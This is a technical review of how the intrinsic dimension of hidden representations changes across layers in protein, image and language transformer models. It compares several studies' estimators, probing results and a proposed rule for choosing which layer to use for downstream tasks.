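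They also checked the assumption of constant density, which held on average out to about the sixth neighbour. However, a point's second neighbour in a quarter of the data is on average its eighth in the full set, so if they ran the check on the full data, the reported estimates extend slightly beyond the range the check covers.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | ID at the first peak | ID after the peak |
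|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35M parameters | 12 | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2, 650M | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2, 3B | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 |
| iGPT-S, 76M | 24 | 512 | about 25 | about 22 |
| iGPT-M, 455M | 36 | 1,024 | about 28 | about 22 |
| iGPT-L, 1.4B | 48 | 1,536 | about 32 | about 22 |

In the protein models, the peak in intrinsic dimension takes up roughly the first third of the layers. A plateau then covers more than half of the network, and in the last layers the intrinsic dimension rises back to about its input value. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this final rise to the training task, which requires the model to return from representing the whole protein to representing individual amino acids.

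Larger models have higher peaks but the same plateau, even though their vectors are up to five times as long. The plateau is also close to the range of 6 to 12 that Facco and others found earlier by comparing aligned protein sequences without a neural network. Valeriani and colleagues infer that the plateau reflects how much protein sequences vary through evolution. The agreement between these rough ranges is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the two sets of coordinates are the same.

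The ID falls much less in the image models than in the protein models. From peak to minimum, it drops by about a third in iGPT-L and by about four fifths in the largest ESM-2 model. The image models reach their minimum at a relative depth of about 0.4, and the two larger iGPT models have a second, lower peak near the end. The minimum ID of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues measured at the last hidden layer of image classifiers, although iGPT was trained without labels. Valeriani and colleagues took this as a hint that the middle of iGPT represents images much as the end of a classifier does.

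The first peak is far below the peak of 100 or more in the convolutional networks. Valeriani and colleagues think the shorter vectors may be part of the reason, and averaging over an image also lowers the estimate. The two studies also used different point clouds, since Ansuini and colleagues profiled one class at a time.

### How neighbours change from layer to layer

An ID profile does not show whether the same inputs stay close together. For that, Valeriani and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap, the average share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. For layers $l$ and $m$ and a cloud of $N$ points, it is

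$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} A_{ij}^{l}\,A_{ij}^{m},$$

where $A_{ij}^{l}$ is 1 if point $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ at layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for points that are neighbours at both layers, so the inner sum counts the neighbours that $i$ has kept. An overlap of 1 means that every point has the same neighbours at both layers. If the layers were unrelated, the overlap would be about $k/N$, which is close to zero for clouds of this size.

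In the first 40% of the ESM-2 layers, a protein keeps about half of its nearest neighbours from one layer to the next, an overlap of about 0.5. On the plateau, the overlap exceeds 0.9 in the larger models. In the image models it rises more gradually, from about 0.7 in the early layers to 0.9 after a relative depth of 0.4. In both families the neighbours change faster again in the last layers. The pattern holds when the number of neighbours $k$ ranges from 1 to 50.

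Valeriani and colleagues conclude that the model rearranges its inputs most during the ID peak. But how much a point's neighbours change between layers depends partly on the ID itself. In a cloud of dimension 6, a point's second neighbour is typically about 12% further away than its first, whereas in one of dimension 32 it is only 2% further. When many points are almost equally distant, a small change in the vectors is enough to swap neighbours. Some of the turnover in neighbours at the peak would therefore occur even if every layer moved the points by the same relative amount. The number of layers also affects turnover, since a 12-layer model has to make larger changes at each layer than a 36-layer one.

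### Where homology and image class appear

Neighbourhood overlap can also compare a layer with a set of labels. It is then the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. This shows which layers place inputs with the same label close together.

For the proteins, Valeriani and colleagues used 10,256 sequences from SCOPe, a database that groups proteins into families and related families into superfamilies. They counted a neighbour as a match if it belonged to the same superfamily but a different family, so the matches are remote homologs. With $k=10$, the overlap starts near zero at the input, grows smoothly during the ID peak, levels off at about 0.8 on the plateau, and is down to 0.4 at the last layer. The plateau layers thus place related proteins near each other even when the relationship is hard to see in the sequence, and the final layers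 partly undo this.

The label overlap for images uses the 300 ImageNet classes and $k=30$. It is highest at a relative depth of about 0.4, and its maximum grows with model size, from 0.15 in iGPT-S to 0.27 in iGPT-M and 0.35 in iGPT-L. Chance would give about 0.003, so these layers group images by class, but even in iGPT-L about two thirds of an image's neighbours come from other classes. In iGPT-M and iGPT-L, the maximum coincides with the minimum of the ID profile. The overlap in iGPT-S peaks at the same depth, although its ID profile lacks the second peak that makes the valley stand out in the larger models.

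For proteins, the ID profile and the label overlap come from different datasets, ProteinNet and SCOPe respectively. In both image and protein models, the abstract property becomes more prominent while the ID is still high or falling, and is strongest once the ID is low.

### The autoencoder reading and the choice of layer

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Valeriani and colleagues think large transformers learn to behave like autoencoders. No layer of a transformer is narrower than the others, so the compression has to occur in how the data points are arranged. They compare the early expansion to kernel methods, which add nonlinear combinations of the original features to make a problem easier to solve. In their view, the fall in ID then corresponds to encoding and the last layers to decoding.

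The largest image model fits the autoencoder analogy best, because its second peak roughly mirrors the first and its label overlap rises and falls almost symmetrically. The protein models fit in that homology fades near the output while the ID returns to its input value. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the second half of an autoencoder receives only the compressed code, whereas each transformer layer adds to the existing vector. The vector may still contain details that no longer influence which inputs are neighbours, and the last layers may use them without reconstructing anything.

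Many people use a model's hidden representations as input for other tasks and take them from the last layer by default. Valeriani and colleagues instead recommend a layer where the intrinsic dimension has a local minimum after its first peak. Finding this layer requires only unlabelled inputs, which is useful in fields such as biology where labels are scarce.

They tried this with the protein model ProtT5-XL-U50. An earlier study had found that searching its last layer found remote homologs better than standard sequence comparison did. Searching a plateau layer instead improved accuracy by about 6% with no further training. The gap between 0.8 and 0.4 in ESM-2 would suggest a much larger improvement, but this search uses a different model and looks only at the nearest neighbour. For proteins, the rule also selects a range of layers rather than one, because the plateau covers more than half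 the network.

### Other protein models and other measures

Valeriani and colleagues found the same peak, plateau and final rise in ProtT5-XL-U50, ESM-1b, ESM-1v and ProtBert. These models differ in architecture, size and training data, so the profile is not unique to ESM-2. However, all of them learn by reconstructing hidden amino acids.

*Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* supports expansion followed by contraction with a different method. Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) joined the vectors of each protein's amino acids into a curve, instead of averaging them, and compared the curves' shapes after removing differences in position and rotation. Each of 1,377 SCOPe proteins thus became a single point in a space of shapes. Because this space is curved, they projected the points onto a flat space that touches it at the average shape, and calculated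 the participation ratio there.

In ESM-2 models of several sizes, the dimension measured by the participation ratio rises over the first layers and falls later, and it rises more in larger models. Ankh, a general-purpose protein model, shows a similar pattern, but the dimension falls more. These results confirm the broad shape of the intrinsic dimension profile but not its values, because the participation ratio is a linear measure and the data points are shapes instead of averages. The curves also have a second peak, which the TwoNN profiles of ESM-2 lack.

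The absolute values of the intrinsic dimension depend on whether special tokens are included. An earlier version of the study included the tokens that mark the start of a sequence in ESM-2 and the end of a sequence in Ankh. Their vectors are much longer than those of other tokens. Excluding these tokens raised the dimension but did not remove the expansion and contraction.

Hakim, Roy and Rahman (2025), in *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models*, also used a linear measure, which estimates how many directions a cloud of vectors is spread evenly across. For whole-protein vectors, the estimate was 3 of 1,024 directions in ProtBERT and ProtXLNet, but 120 of 512 in ProteinBERT, which also learns from descriptions of what proteins do. A single figure for "protein models" could therefore hide large differences between them. They did not measure a profile across layers, so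 their results neither support nor contradict an ID peak.

### Testing the rule on newer protein models

Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) tested the layer-choice rule most directly, in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*. They examined 13 models, including the newer ESMC and the ProGen2 family, which predicts the next amino acid instead of hidden ones. At every layer they trained simple classifiers or regressors for up to 15 tasks, from recognising a protein's superfamily to predicting its melting temperature. They compared the results with the TwoNN estimate, the neighbourhood overlap and the share of variance in the first ten principal components.

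The results strongly support the warning against using the last layer. The last layer was the best choice in only 21% of the 186 combinations of model and task with linear methods, and in 16% with prediction from the ten nearest neighbours. The table shows the nearest-neighbour scores for recognising superfamilies, the task closest to the earlier homology test. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

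| Model | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650M | 0.893 | 0.605 |
| ESM-2, 3B | 0.880 | 0.656 |
| ESMC, 600M | 0.881 | 0.313 |
| ProtT5 | 0.871 | 0.705 |
| ProGen2 Large | 0.749 | 0.545 |
| ProtGPT2 | 0.785 | 0.660 |

The drop is largest in ESMC, but it also occurs in ProGen2 and ProtGPT2, so it isn't limited to models that fill in hidden amino acids.

Joeres and colleagues found that neither the ID nor the other geometric measures identified the best layer across tasks, and they advise finding that layer by testing. On SCOPe proteins, the ID grew in the early layers and the best layers for recognising folds were fairly deep, which is compatible with the earlier findings. But on most datasets the ID stayed below 10 at most layers, which leaves little room for a distinct peak and valley. Several of these datasets consist of slightly altered versions of one or a few proteins,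 so a rule derived from collections of very different proteins is of little use there. One contains about 54,000 mutants of a single fluorescent protein, and the best layers for predicting their brightness are close to the input.

Choosing a layer from the valley fails as a general method. It may still give reasonable results for diverse proteins, since Joeres and colleagues do not report how much accuracy a user would lose by doing so.

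How closely a task resembles the model's training did help explain the differences. For tasks about individual amino acids, such as predicting local structure, performance improved through almost all the layers. For tasks about whole proteins, it usually peaked earlier and then declined. When Joeres and colleagues trained ESM-2 150M further on six whole-protein tasks, performance on them generally rose all the way to the last layers, while performance on the original training task got worse. The depth at which a property is easiest to recover therefore depends on what the last layers have learned to predict. This also fits the convolutional classifiers, because training on class labels does not push their last layers away from representing class.

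The rule was attractive mainly because it needs no labels, but a modest number of labels may make it unnecessary. In tests with the ESM-2 models, 15% of a task's data was consistently enough to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best performance.

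## Profiles measured in language models

The idea of an abstraction phase is based on profiles that Cheng and colleagues measured in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so differences between their profiles cannot come from the number of layers or the vector length. The models differ in their training text and in some design details. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, while the other four run them one after the other.

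Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections: BookCorpus (novels), the Pile (web pages, code, books and papers) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). The sequences could stop anywhere, even mid-sentence. They divided the sequences from each collection into five sets of 10,000 and ran every set through five models, which gave 75 profiles of last-token clouds. They got very similar results when they repeated the work for Pythia and OPT with sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile.

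They estimated the ID with GRIDE. For each pair of model and collection, they chose the neighbourhood scale $k$ by eye, looking for a plateau, and used the same $k$ at every layer. Most values were 32 or 64, but they ranged from 16 for OPT to 128 for Mistral. A difference in height between two models' curves may partly reflect the choice of $k$, so it is harder to interpret than the shape of one model's curve.

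### The peak in five models of similar size

The estimated ID was in the tens. In four of the models, the peak starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.53 to 0.72. OPT is also the only one of the five that uses an older way of encoding token positions and an older activation function (the nonlinear step inside the feed-forward network), but one exception is not enough to tell whether either difference matters.

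All five curves rise again towards the output, forming a second peak. This peak is lower than the first in four models, but just as high in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse it further. Their account of a central high-dimensional phase concerns the first peak, but in OLMo, height alone does not justify choosing the first peak over the second.

The choice of text changed the height of the peak more than its position. BookCorpus gave lower values than the other two collections in every model, but the peak began at nearly the same layer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that BookCorpus, which contains only novels in lower case, is the collection least like the models' training data.

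Cheng and colleagues also profiled Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters on WikiText. Both have a similar peak, and its height grows with model size. The increase is much larger from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion. Vector length increases by 60% over the first step and by 25% over the second. They note that the height of the peak does not grow in proportion to vector length.

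### Where a peak begins and ends

Statements such as "the peak runs from layer 7 to layer 20" depend on a rule for drawing the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the inflection point where the curve's fall stops getting steeper and starts to level off. Their definition of the beginning is ambiguous. They define it as the last layer before the maximum whose ID is at least as high as at the end, which, taken literally, is almost always the layer just before the maximum. They probably meant to count backwards from the maximum for as long as the curve stays at or above that height.

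An invented profile of 16 layers shows how the rule works:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 10 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The maximum is 28, at layer 7. After it the curve drops by 1, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The steepest drop is between layers 9 and 10, so the inflection point lies between them and has to be rounded to one or the other. If the peak ends at layer 10, where the ID is 20, it begins at layer 5, the first layer with an ID of at least 20. If it ends at layer 9, where the ID is 24, it begins at layer 6. Other plausible rules give still different results:

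| Rule | Layers in the peak | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection point, rounded to layer 10 | 5 to 10 | 6 |
| Inflection point, rounded to layer 9 | 6 to 9 | 4 |
| ID within 10% of the maximum | 6 to 8 | 3 |
| ID at least half the maximum | 4 to 15 | 12 |

The last rule even includes the small second peak at layer 15.

An error in one estimate can also move the boundaries. If the ID at layer 8 were 25 instead of 27, the curve would drop by 3 and then by only 1, which would put an inflection point at layer 8. The peak would then span layers 6 to 8 instead of layers 5 to 10, although its maximum would be the same.

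The peak's width matters because much of the evidence for an abstraction phase consists of other changes within the peak. A peak from layer 7 to layer 20 covers 14 of 32 layers, so a change at a random layer would fall inside it 44% of the time. OPT's peak covers only seven layers, or 22%, so a match in that model is more informative. The position of the maximum does not depend on how the peak's boundaries are defined, but small errors can move the maximum by several layers if the curve has a flat top.

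### A larger model and longer texts

Valeriani and colleagues briefly examined language with the methods they had used for proteins and images. They used sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, they did not find a second peak like the one in the larger image models. The profile of Llama-2-70B (70 billion parameters) had three peaks and two local minima.

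The first minimum in Llama-2-70B is at a relative depth of 0.3, which is also where an input's nearest neighbours share its sentiment label most often. Four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied are inside their peak at that depth. The two studies used different models, texts, estimators and ways of turning a sequence into a point, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues called their language results preliminary and did not explain the behaviour after the second peak.

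The closest replication of the five-model study is *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which kept the last-token cloud but used TwoNN and sequences of 100 words. Two of its six models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were also in the five-model study. The others were Gemma-2-9b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B. All six had an ID peak in the middle layers, so the peak does not depend on GRIDE or on very short sequences.

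The second peak was less consistent. Baroni and colleagues report one near the end of the network in OLMo-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5, but not in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, where Cheng and colleagues had found a small one. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the text, the estimator or the threshold for calling a small bump a peak.

Baroni and colleagues also found that maximum ID mostly increased with input length. It was highest for the 100-word sequences, lower for constructed sentences of 18 words and lower still for those of 8 to 13 words. However, the constructed sentences resemble each other far more than random passages do, which could also explain their lower ID. The similar results for 20 and 128 tokens in the earlier study suggest that length alone has a smaller effect.

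### Six small models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* compares six models, a small and a larger one from each of three families. At each layer, the cloud contains the vector of every token in randomly chosen WikiText passages, about 1,800 points in total. Unlike a last-token or within-prompt cloud, it mixes differences between words in the same passage with differences between passages.

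The table gives the highest estimate in each model, leaving out the input layer, and the maximum-likelihood (ML) estimate at the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | TwoNN, peak | ML, peak | ML, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
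| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the ID peaks in the middle layers and falls towards the output. The paper calls this an hourglass pattern, which is confusing because an hourglass is narrowest in the middle.

The peak heights are similar under TwoNN. Within each family, the larger model is at least twice as wide, but its peak is only 2 to 7% higher. With the ML estimator, the increase is 10 to 17%. These small increases suggest that, over this range of sizes, peak height depends more on the text and the way the points were sampled than on model width. This is consistent with the clear growth between the 2.8B and 6.9B versions of Pythia, which are larger models measured with a different kind of point cloud.

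Some of the agreement may also come from the shared sample size. Estimates of 20 or more from only 1,800 points are probably too low, which could hide part of any difference between the models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters, and used ID profiles to decide how large the experts at each depth should be. The models are small by current standards and use only about 250 and 560 million parameters per token, respectively.

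Wang and colleagues collected 20,000 token vectors from many texts at each layer, kept a random 5,000 and applied TwoNN. They fitted a line to the ratios after discarding the largest 10%. The two models have different numbers of layers, but their profiles are similar when plotted against relative depth:

| Relative depth | 3.4B model (12 layers) | 8B model (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
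| 0.50 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Peak | 14.1, at 0.58 | 15.0, at 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

Intrinsic dimension peaks once in each model, slightly past the middle. It then declines gently, to about 70% of its maximum at the last layer.

The early part of the curve is unusually low, with an ID of 2.1 after the first layer in both models. At the input, the estimate is below 0.2 because repeated tokens have identical vectors, which violates the assumptions of TwoNN. After one layer, the copies of a word have probably moved apart only slightly, so a token's nearest neighbours are still mostly copies of the same word. If so, some of the later rise would reflect the effect of context on individual words. This is a plausible early step in processing language, but it is less than extracting grammar and meaning.

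These profiles also test the boundary rule on real data. In the 8B model the inflection point falls at layer 11, where the ID is 13.979. Layer 8 is just below that at 13.967, so the peak covers only layers 9 to 11. In the 3.4B model the peak covers layers 7 to 9, and layer 6 misses by 0.05. Differences this small are unlikely to mean anything. If the peak instead included every layer with at least half the maximum ID, it would cover 12 of the 16 layers in the 8B model and 9 of the 12 in the 3.4B model.

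### A late peak that depends on the final words

Osman and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from 2025, and found that the curve changed with the variety of words at the end of the inputs. Each input was a Wikipedia passage that stopped at a noun, and they used that noun's vector. They always used 10,000 passages but varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000.

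At each neighbourhood scale, most of these sets gave a curve that stayed in either a low or a high range at every layer. One set with an intermediate number of nouns gave a curve that started low and climbed to a pronounced peak in the last layers. These shapes depend on which passages are neighbours. In the early and middle layers, passages ending in the same noun form tight clusters, so an estimator that uses few enough neighbours stays inside one cluster. The clusters loosen near the output, and in the sets with the most varied nouns, the share of those neighbours that end in the same noun falls from nearly all to between 20 and 40%. The estimator then measures differences between nouns as well as between contexts of the same noun.

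The same effect may contribute to the second peak that Cheng and colleagues found. Their sequences stop at arbitrary places, so common words such as "the" probably end hundreds of the 10,000 sequences in a set, while most other words end only a few. A neighbourhood of a given size could therefore lie within one word's cluster for some points and span several clusters for others. Repeating their measurement with a controlled mix of final words would show how much of the second peak remains.

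### Features that recur and features that vary

The table compares the position of the first or only peak across studies. The depths for the five-model study are the approximate boundaries of the peak, while those for the mixture-of-experts models are the position of the maximum. The protein and image models are included for comparison.

| Study | Models | Points in the cloud | Estimator | Relative depth of the peak | Later peaks |
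|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Pythia-6.9B | Last tokens | GRIDE | 0.2 to 0.6 | One, as high as the first in OLMo |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Last tokens | GRIDE | 0.53 to 0.72 | One, lower |
| Baroni and colleagues | Six models, 7B to 14B | Last tokens | TwoNN | Middle layers | One in OLMo-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Averages over tokens | TwoNN | Before 0.3 | Two |
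| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | Six models, 124M to 1.5B | All tokens of many passages | TwoNN and ML | Middle layers | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts, 3.4B and 8B | Random tokens from many texts | TwoNN | 0.58 and 0.56 | None |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 (proteins) | Averages over tokens | TwoNN | First third | None, but a final rise |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT (images) | Averages over tokens | TwoNN | Before 0.4 | One in the two larger models |

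Intrinsic dimension peaks between the input and the output in every language model in the table, which covers three kinds of point cloud and models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* also finds hunchbacked curves using a maximum-likelihood estimator, and *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* reports a high-dimensional phase when the input is image captions.

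The position of the peak is much less consistent. A peak reported in the "middle layers" may start a fifth of the way through the network or after the halfway point. The clouds averaged over tokens have the earliest peaks in the table, for language as well as for proteins and images, which suggests that averaging may move the peak towards the input. Comparing both kinds of cloud in the same model on the same text would test this.

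The shape after the peak varies even more. The ID may decline steadily, as in the mixture-of-experts models, or rise to one or two further peaks. Language models do not consistently show a deep valley like the one in protein models. This limits where Valeriani and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer can be used, because a profile that only declines after its peak has no local minimum before the output.

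It is unclear whether instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant, changes the model's profile. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used the version of Mistral without instruction tuning, and none of the comparisons above is between a model and its own instruction-tuned version.

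## What the layers at the peak encode

To test whether the ID peak is related to abstraction, Cheng and colleagues trained probes at every layer of their five models, using five tasks from a standard collection for testing sentence representations. In each task, the model reads a sentence and the probe has to predict a property of that sentence from the last token's vector.

| Task | What the probe must tell | Accuracy around the ID peak |
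|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Drops sharply from the start of the peak or shortly before |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 listed words occurs in the sentence | Drops after the first few layers, most clearly while the ID rises, and partly recovers after the peak |
| Word order | Whether two adjacent words have swapped places | Reaches its maximum, or nearly, within the peak |
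| Coordination | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Same |
| Odd word | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Same |

"The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility" is an example of the odd-word task. The replacement is always the same part of speech as the original word, so grammar alone is not enough to detect it.

Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Such a probe can sometimes score well by memorising its training examples, so Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These control probes performed at chance at every layer, which means the accuracy on the real labels comes from information in the vectors.

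OPT is the most informative of the five models because its peak is so late. In OPT, sentence length stays fairly easy to recover until the peak begins, and the three abstract tasks reach their best accuracy later than in the other models. Middle depth alone therefore cannot explain why these changes coincide with the peak. However, sentence length may stay recoverable longer in OPT for another reason. OPT adds a vector for each token's position to the input, so the last token's vector contains the sentence length from the start. The other four models handle position inside the attention step. This difference would not explain why the decline begins at the peak, or the results on the abstract tasks.

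The abstract tasks gave the same pattern in Pythia 2.8B and 12B. Baroni and colleagues repeated them on their six models with TwoNN profiles. They call the results somewhat noisy, but accuracy again tended to be highest within the peak.

Cheng and colleagues left out the other five tasks in the collection. Probes for verb tense and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural scored almost perfectly at all layers, and the researchers suspected that these probes relied on accidental cues in the data. Two tasks about parse tree structure gave results that were hard to interpret. This leaves word order as the only test of syntax. If the near-perfect scores don't come from accidental cues, some grammatical information is available well before the peak.

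### Sentiment and toxicity

In a second set of tests, on practical tasks, Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 25,000 reviews, and toxic online comments from harmless ones, using 30,588 comments. They left the language models unchanged, trained the classifiers on 80% of the examples and measured accuracy on the rest. In all five models, accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the ID peak and stayed high afterwards. The ID profiles were computed from generic 20-token passages, yet they predicted where accuracy would level off on quite different texts.

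Neither task requires much abstraction. Counting words such as "awful" and "wonderful" can classify many film reviews correctly. Accuracy could also be low in the early layers because the last token's vector does not yet contain enough information from a long review. That explanation is less convincing for the probing tasks, which use single sentences, because the last token's vector in those sentences carries information about the other words from the first few layers on.

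### Information imbalance

Probes detect only the properties that someone has thought to label. To compare layers without labels, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, which measures how well nearest neighbours in one representation predict closeness in another. For representations $A$ and $B$ of the same $N$ inputs, take the nearest neighbour of point $i$ in $A$ and let $R_i$ be its rank among the neighbours of $i$ in $B$. The information imbalance is the average of these ranks, multiplied by $2/N$:

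$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}.$$

Suppose five points lie along a line in both representations:

| Point | Position in $A$ | Position in $B$ | Nearest neighbour in $A$ | Its rank in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | b | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | a | 1 |
| c | 3 | 9 | b | 3 |
| d | 7 | 5 | c | 2 |
| e | 12 | 14 | d | 2 |

The ranks sum to 9, so $\Delta(A \to B) = 2 \times 9/25 = 0.72$. In the other direction the ranks sum to 10, which gives 0.80. If the two representations were unrelated, the average rank would be 2.5 and $\Delta$ would be about 1. The lowest possible value is $2/N$, which is 0.4 for five points and 0.0002 for 10,000.

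The two directions can differ much more when one representation contains more information than the other. Suppose $A$ records each person's street position and floor, and $B$ records only street position. People who are close in $A$ are also close in $B$, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is low. But two people at the same street position may live twenty floors apart, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is high.

Baroni and colleagues checked the measure on sentence pairs with known relationships. It was close to 0 for active sentences and their passive paraphrases, and close to 1 for unrelated sentences.

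### Changes in neighbours at the peak

In Llama-3, OPT and Pythia, the information imbalance from a layer to the first layer is highest around the ID peak. Mistral has a local peak there, and the pattern in OLMo is less clear. So sequences that are nearest neighbours at the ID peak are often far apart at the first layer. Near the input, the last token's vector depends mostly on the token itself, so many of these neighbours probably end in different words. This fits the loss of surface information seen in the probing results. The loss may be less complete in other models, since Osman and colleagues found that passages ending in the same noun stay clustered through the middle layers of Qwen3-8B.

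For each layer, Cheng and colleagues also counted how many consecutive later layers have an information imbalance of at most 0.1 from it. The count dips at the ID peak, so a point's neighbours at the peak soon stop predicting its neighbours in later layers. The threshold is fairly loose, because with 10,000 points a value of 0.1 means that a point's nearest neighbour at one layer is on average its 500th nearest at the other.

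As in the protein and image models, some of this turnover could be a by-product of the high dimension, which makes neighbours easy to swap. But if that were the main cause, inputs should have mostly different neighbours at the peak layers of different models. Cheng and colleagues instead found low information imbalance between the two peaks in every pair of models. This holds even for pairs with OPT, so the match depends on the peaks rather than on layer depth. The match is also good evidence that the neighbours at the peak reflect something about the text, although it does not show what.

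Some layers outside the peak also match across models. The agreement is often one-sided. The peak layers of OPT and Pythia, which have the highest ID, predict neighbours in other models better than those models predict neighbours in OPT and Pythia. The information imbalance between OPT and Pythia is very small in both directions.

These results depend partly on the choice of measure. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives, and only linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs, gave interpretable results. Those results broadly agreed with the ones from information imbalance. One of the other two measures was neighbourhood overlap, which Valeriani and colleagues relied on for proteins and images.

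### Do better models have higher or earlier peaks?

If the peak is where a model completes its analysis of the text, reaching it sooner would leave more layers for predicting the next token. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token, which is lower for better models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares how the data points rank on two quantities. Surprisal tended to be lower when the peak was higher ($\rho = -0.46$, $p = 0.09$) and when it began earlier ($\rho = 0.65$, $p = 0.01$).

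Each correlation is based on 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three text collections. These points are not independent, but the p-values are about what one would get if they were. The three points from each model share the same weights, and the model's peak starts at nearly the same layer in all three collections. For the start of the peak, the effective sample size is therefore closer to five than to 15. With five points, the possible correlations nearest to 0.65 are 0.6 and 0.7, with two-sided p-values of 0.35 and 0.23. Only a perfect match between the two rankings would bring the p-value below 0.05.

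OPT alone could also account for much of the correlation. It is an older model and has by far the latest peak. If its three points ranked last on both quantities and the other 12 showed no relationship, the expected correlation would still be about 0.48.

The weaker correlation, the one with peak height, could come from differences between the texts rather than between the models. BookCorpus gave the lowest ID in every model. If its lower-case novels are also the hardest text to predict, the correlation would be negative even if the models were all equally good.

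Surprisal is also an imperfect way to compare models that split text into tokens differently. On one set of artificial sentences, Baroni and colleagues measured an average surprisal per token of 5.39 for Llama-3-8B and 4.77 for the older Pythia-12B, but few people would take the lower figure to mean that Pythia is the better model.

A more convincing test would compare many models trained on the same text with the same vocabulary. The three sizes of Pythia allow a small version of this comparison, and their peaks get higher with size. The link between an early peak and a good model remains a reasonable hypothesis, but these 15 points give it little support.

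### Peak or valley

Sentiment is the one property that both Cheng and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues studied in language models. Cheng and colleagues' classifiers levelled off within the ID peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues found that neighbours in Llama-2-70B shared a sentiment label most often at a local minimum of the ID. At the depth of that minimum, four of Cheng and colleagues' five models are still inside their peak. The two groups may therefore agree about how deep in the network sentiment becomes prominent and disagree only about whether the ID is at a peak or a local minimum there.

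Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to differences in method: last token or average, and trained classifier or neighbour labels.

If averaging moves the ID peak towards the input, the same layer could fall inside the peak of a last-token cloud but after the peak of a mean-pooled one. Valeriani and colleagues tested the effect of averaging in a convolutional network for small images. Averaging lowered the ID, especially in the early layers, but the profile kept its bell shape. They compared averages with the full set of activations rather than with a last token, so their test does not show whether the peak moves between last-token and mean-pooled clouds in a language model.

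An invented example shows how much classifiers and nearest neighbours can differ. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ along one direction, with centres 0.4 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. A linear classifier that splits them halfway would be right about 98% of the time. Suppose the reviews also vary along 30 other directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The average squared distance between two reviews is then about 60, and the gap between the groups contributes only 0.16 when their labels differ. A review's nearest neighbours would share its label only slightly more often than chance. If later layers shrank the other 30 directions enough, nearest neighbours would usually share a label, but the classifier's accuracy would hardly change.

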